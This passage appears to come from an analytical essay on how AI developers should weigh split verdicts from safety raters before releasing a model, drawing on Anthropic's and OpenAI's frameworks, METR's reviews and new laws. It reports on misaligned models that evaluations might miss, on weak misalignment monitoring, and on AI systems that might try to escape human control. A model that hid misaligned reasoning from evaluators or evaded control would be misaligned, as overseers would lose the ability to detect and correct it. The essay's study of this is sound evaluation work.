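The cost rule also changes how a split between experts should count. Suppose three equally credible experts put the probability of danger at 0.1%, 1% and 20%, and the limit is 5%. Two of the three would release the model, but the average probability is 7%, so it should be withheld. Unlike a majority vote, the average reflects how worried the third expert is. But it is reliable only if that expert's estimate is, and someone who gives 20% to everything shouldn't have this much influence.

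### How many flags should stop a release

Many graders give verdicts instead of scores or probabilities. Suppose five raters judge independently, and each catches 70% of harmful cases and wrongly flags 5% of safe ones. The chance that at least three of them flag a harmful case is:

10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² + 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 0.7⁵ = 84%

Suppose five raters each independently miss 30% of harmful cases and wrongly flag 5% of safe ones. If the panel flags a case whenever at least one rater does, it catches 1 − 0.3⁵ = 99.8% of harmful cases but also wrongly flags 1 − 0.95⁵ = 23% of safe ones.

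The last two columns of the table show the results when raters share errors. In 40% of cases, the five raters are assumed to give the same verdict, as if they were one rater, and in the rest they are assumed to judge independently. This makes the correlation between their errors 0.4, close to the 0.39 that Kohli measured among AI graders.

| Flags needed | Harms caught, independent raters | Safe cases flagged, independent raters | Harms caught, shared errors | Safe cases flagged, shared errors |
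|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 99.8% | 23% | 88% | 16% |
| Two | 97% | 2.3% | 86% | 3.4% |
| Three | 84% | 0.1% | 78% | 2.1% |

When examiners share errors, the one-flag rule misses 12% of harms instead of 0.24%, or 50 times as many. The majority rule wrongly flags about 20 times as many safe cases as before. A developer who assumes independence will therefore overestimate how safe either rule is.

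Whether the one-flag rule is worth its false alarms depends on how common harm is. If 100 of 10,000 cases are harmful and raters judge independently, lowering the threshold from three flags to two catches 13 more harmful cases and adds about 210 false alarms, or 16 for each extra harmful case caught. Lowering it from two flags to one catches three more and adds about 2,000 false alarms, or roughly 700 for each. A developer who chooses the one-flag rule over the two-flag rule must think a missed harm is at least 700 times as bad as a false alarm.

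A veto can also encourage raters to flag too many models. If people blame raters for harms they missed but never for safe models they blocked, raters have an incentive to flag anything doubtful. If each rater's false-alarm rate rose from 5% to 10%, five raters who each held a veto would block 41% of safe releases. After a few such delays, managers may stop taking flags seriously or stop inviting the raters who raise them.

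Averaging has the opposite weakness. If four graders rate a plan's danger at 10 and a fifth rates it at 90 after noticing that a supposedly missing step is there, the average is 26, far below a threshold of 50. The fifth grader may well be right, and calculating the average more carefully won't show it.

Evaluators can reduce both problems by having a single flag trigger a second review rather than block the release. Suppose any flag sends a case to a fresh panel of five, which stops it if at least two members flag it. If the two panels' errors are independent, this catches 97% of harms and wrongly stops only 0.5% of safe cases, but almost a quarter of safe cases need a second panel. A rater who raises a flag should also have to name the suspected flaw, so that the second panel can look for it after recording its own verdicts.

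### Using a split to decide what to check

Besides releasing, restricting or withholding a model, a developer can usually wait and gather more evidence. The cost rule shows how long it is worth waiting. Suppose a model has a 6.7% chance of being dangerous, withholding it for a year means a loss of 100 units, and releasing it means a loss of 1,000 if it is dangerous. Without more evidence, releasing it has the lower expected loss, at 67 units.

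Now suppose the developer can get one more independent review, which flags 70% of dangerous models and 5% of safe ones:

- The review flags the model with a probability of 9.3%. The chance that it is dangerous then rises to 50%, so the developer withholds it, which adds 0.093 × 100 = 9 to the average cost.
- The review misses a dangerous model with a probability of 2.0%, which adds 0.020 × 1,000 = 20.

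The average cost falls from 67 to 29, so the review is worth up to about 37 units. If the cost of withholding accumulates evenly over the year, the developer could delay the release by more than four months for the review and still have a lower average cost than without it.

Another review helps only if it addresses the cause of the split, as the table shows.

| What the graders disagree about | What to do next | What can then settle it |
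|---|---|---|
| One scores every plan higher than the other does | Have both grade plans with agreed scores | A correction for strictness |
| Whether a laboratory step would work | Test the step under safe conditions | The result of the test |
| They saw different answers from the model | Run the prompts again and let both grade every answer | The rate of harmful answers |
| One of them might have been careless | Ask both to regrade some answers without telling them | Each grader's own consistency |
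| How much partial help should count | Put the choice to whoever is responsible | A written policy |

A developer who orders more tests to settle the last row is only postponing a choice.

Developers can also abuse the option to gather evidence. The majority panel described above wrongly clears a dangerous case 16% of the time. If a developer convenes up to three panels and counts only a favourable verdict, a dangerous model is cleared 41% of the time (1 − 0.84³). The plan therefore has to set the number of reviews beforehand and require that all of them count.

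### Precautionary classifications

In 2025, two developers acted on doubts about biological risk before resolving them. Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4 under its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) standard, a stricter set of safeguards, although it had "not yet determined" whether the model's capabilities required them. Its policy called for the stricter standard if a model reached a danger threshold, or if the company hadn't established that the model was sufficiently far below it. The second condition created a guard band below the threshold, but the policy didn't specify its width.

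OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent, a model that carries out tasks on a computer, as having High biological and chemical capability. It acknowledged in the *ChatGPT agent system card* that it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm, its threshold for High. OpenAI later made the same choice for gpt-5-thinking, in almost the same words. NTI, an organisation that works on nuclear and biological threats, praised the ChatGPT agent decision in *Risky Business* as the kind of precaution that reduces the risks of new technologies.

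These decisions were easier because the developers could still release their models. Anthropic aimed its new restrictions narrowly at chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, so most users would seldom notice them. It did expect them to block some legitimate questions, and said it might remove them if later tests showed that Opus 4 was below the threshold. If a safeguard causes little disruption and the developer can reverse it, even a small probability of danger justifies it.

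Suppose that withholding a model costs 100, releasing a dangerous one costs 10,000, and safeguards cost 5 and prevent 80% of the harm. If the developer can only release or withhold the model, then under the cost rule, it should withhold the model when the probability of danger is above 1%. If it can also add safeguards, it should release the model without them below about 0.06%, release it with them between about 0.06% and 4.75%, and withhold it above 4.75%.

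The upper limit depends heavily on the 80%. If the safeguards stop only 40% of the harm, the limit falls to 1.6%. *ChatGPT agent evals and safeguards* points out that OpenAI's argument for safety rested on its safeguards for the first time, not just on the model's lack of dangerous capabilities. Graders who can't agree about a capability therefore still have to agree about whether the safeguards work. Red-teaming tests this, and it produces split verdicts too.

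Precaution also only postpones the original question. A developer can respond to doubt by moving up one level, but then it has to show that the model doesn't need the level above that, where safeguards cost more and may not exist yet. Anthropic, for example, had to rule out the need for even stronger protections before it released Opus 4 under ASL-3.

### Who makes the decision

Companies' safety frameworks specify who signs off on a release in more detail than how to handle disagreement among examiners. Under OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends what to do, company leadership decides, and a board committee oversees the process. Google's 2025 framework leaves the decision to the company's governance bodies. If experts' ratings are 3, 3 and 0, a rule about who signs off doesn't determine whether the decision-maker sees all three ratings or only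 a summary.

The third version of Anthropic's framework leaves the company more room for judgment. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports the critic Nathan Calvin's objection that this version drops the company's unilateral commitment to slow down or stop if it can't give enough assurance about risk. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defends the change as necessary for flexibility. Flexibility helps when a fixed threshold turns out to measure the wrong thing, as several biology thresholds have, but it also lets the company choose how to treat a disagreement between examiners after it knows their verdicts.

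Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which oversees the company, can request an outside review of the August 2026 risk report but had not done so when Mowshowitz discussed the report in *Anthropic Risk Report*. According to Anthropic's published contents list, the report does include a review by Claude, the company's own model. Claude may find gaps in an argument, but it can't count as an independent rater because Anthropic trained it.

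Any of these arrangements would work better if the decision-maker received the scores and reasons that graders recorded before any discussion, and if anyone who decided against a grader's warning had to write down why. A later reviewer could then check whether the warning was wrong or the company just overruled it.

### Agreeing on the verdict but not on the reasons

Outside reviews of Anthropic's risk reports show how much a shared verdict can hide. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) of METR examined the company's case that misalignment in its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm as of July 2026. A misaligned model pursues aims its developer doesn't want. The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right.

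They reached that view mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because they trusted Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version also made them think its monitoring was weaker than public evidence suggested.

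The reasons matter because they determine how long the verdict will last. If a model is safe because its developer aligned it well, its successor may be safe too, but if it is safe because it isn't capable enough to do great harm, the verdict no longer holds once a more capable model arrives. A form with only "low" and "high" as options would show METR and Anthropic in agreement and leave out their different reasons.

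The same thing had happened before. In its review of Anthropic's 2025 sabotage report, METR (2025) accepted that the risk from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was low. But it was slightly less confident because it thought Opus 4 could in theory be doing a good deal of "instinctual" misaligned reasoning that Anthropic's evaluations wouldn't make obvious. METR's (2026) main disagreement with the sabotage report for Opus 4.6 was also about what the tests could miss, specifically how sensitive the alignment assessment was.

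In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's claim that there was very little risk from Opus 4.6 automating research and development. METR agreed with the claim, but said it would probably have disagreed if it had seen only Anthropic's evidence. It agreed because of its own tests and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any important field.

According to METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, Anthropic's evidence consisted largely of a survey of 16 staff. METR criticised the survey's small sample, framing and coarse questions, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". Sixteen answers can't support much confidence. Even if 16 randomly chosen employees had all answered no, up to 17% of their colleagues might still have said yes (the one-sided 95% bound).

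A later dispute was over a true borderline case. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from the models of July 2026 was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares Anthropic's public and private statements. In the public report, Anthropic acknowledged a significant speed-up of its research from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true factor was above 2.

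METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators. To rule out a factor of 2 with a 95% guard band, the estimate's standard error would have to be below 0.02, or about 1%. Such precision is not achievable here. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were very uncertain about how to combine it. "Not yet by a factor of 2" was a defensible best guess, but a rule with any reasonable guard band would have treated the threshold as possibly crossed.

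METR's staff apparently didn't all agree either. Brinsa reports that most of those who worked on the assessment thought Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast. Readers can't weigh the majority's reasons because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The company said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers.

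### What the law requires

Lawmakers have begun to require disclosure and outside assessment, but not reports of disagreement:

- **California:** SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework. When they release a new frontier model, they must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and say how far outside evaluators took part.
- **New York:** The RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours.
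- **Illinois:** SB 315 will require large frontier developers to undergo an independent audit every year, starting in 2028.
- **European Union:** The AI Act requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them and test them adversarially. A voluntary code of practice adds independent outside evaluators, with some exceptions, and asks companies to leave a safety margin for uncertainty in their assessments.

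The European safety margin is the closest of these to a guard band, though the code doesn't say how wide it must be. None of the duties listed here requires developers to report how often their graders disagreed. A developer in California could write in its summary that outside experts took part and leave out that one objected. An Illinois auditor who checks whether a company followed its own framework would flag a missing record of dissent only if the framework required one.

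Lawmakers could close this gap by requiring developers to publish the same facts about raters and their disagreements that a red-teaming report should disclose, whenever a release depends on a judgment. But the state rules may not last. Mowshowitz reports that, according to Calvin, a draft bill Anthropic shared with Congress would override significant parts of state law.

### Who chooses the assessor

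A good rule for splits achieves little if the developer can choose the assessors. Suppose assessors' strictness varies with a standard deviation of 4 points, and a model would score 48 on average across all of them. On average, the most lenient of five assessors would score it about 4.7 points lower, at 43.3, which is just under the limit of 43.4. A developer who knows the assessors' habits can therefore get the model through the guard band without anyone giving a dishonest score.

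Pressure on assessors can have the same effect. Driving examiners in Britain have allegedly been pressured to raise pass rates, though the Driver and Vehicle Standards Agency denies this. Pass rates alone can't settle the dispute, because they would also rise if learners prepared better. A better test would have a second examiner, independent of the agency's management, sit in on a random sample of driving tests and grade them separately. If the agency's examiners passed many drivers whom the outside examiners failed, and rarely the reverse, that would show they were more lenient, but not that anyone had told them to be.

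Anthropic's arrangement with METR has drawn similar suspicion. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team would get access like an employee's and publish its results, and said that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they assess. Gyges's *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026) argues that METR is nevertheless too close to the company, too small and too easy to dismiss. METR has about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands. METR takes no cash from AI companies for its work, but accepts free use of their models. It has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them.

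These ties are a good reason not to rely on METR alone, but METR doesn't seem to simply approve what Anthropic writes. It called one risk report's evidence inadequate and another's far from adequate, and published both judgments. Gyges's point about power is harder to answer. Anthropic could have vetoed the October review, though it neither did so nor redacted anything. For the November assessment, Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, but METR had the right to disclose any redactions, so readers could at least see that evidence was missing.

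Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that talk of auditing is premature because researchers have no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to escape human control. Even with better access and stricter independence, auditors can't verify a claim if nobody knows what evidence would verify it. Until such methods exist, she wants the evidence to be public, so that standards don't have to rest on judgments that outsiders can't examine.

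Publishing everything from biological evaluations would be dangerous, and Anthropic has commercial reasons to resist full publication of other evaluations. A second assessor with the same access as METR would partly substitute for full publication. Anthropic also works with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, but they can check METR's judgment only if they assess the same question from the same evidence. A regulator could choose the second assessor, have both assessors record their verdicts before they speak to each other, and publish the two verdicts side by side.
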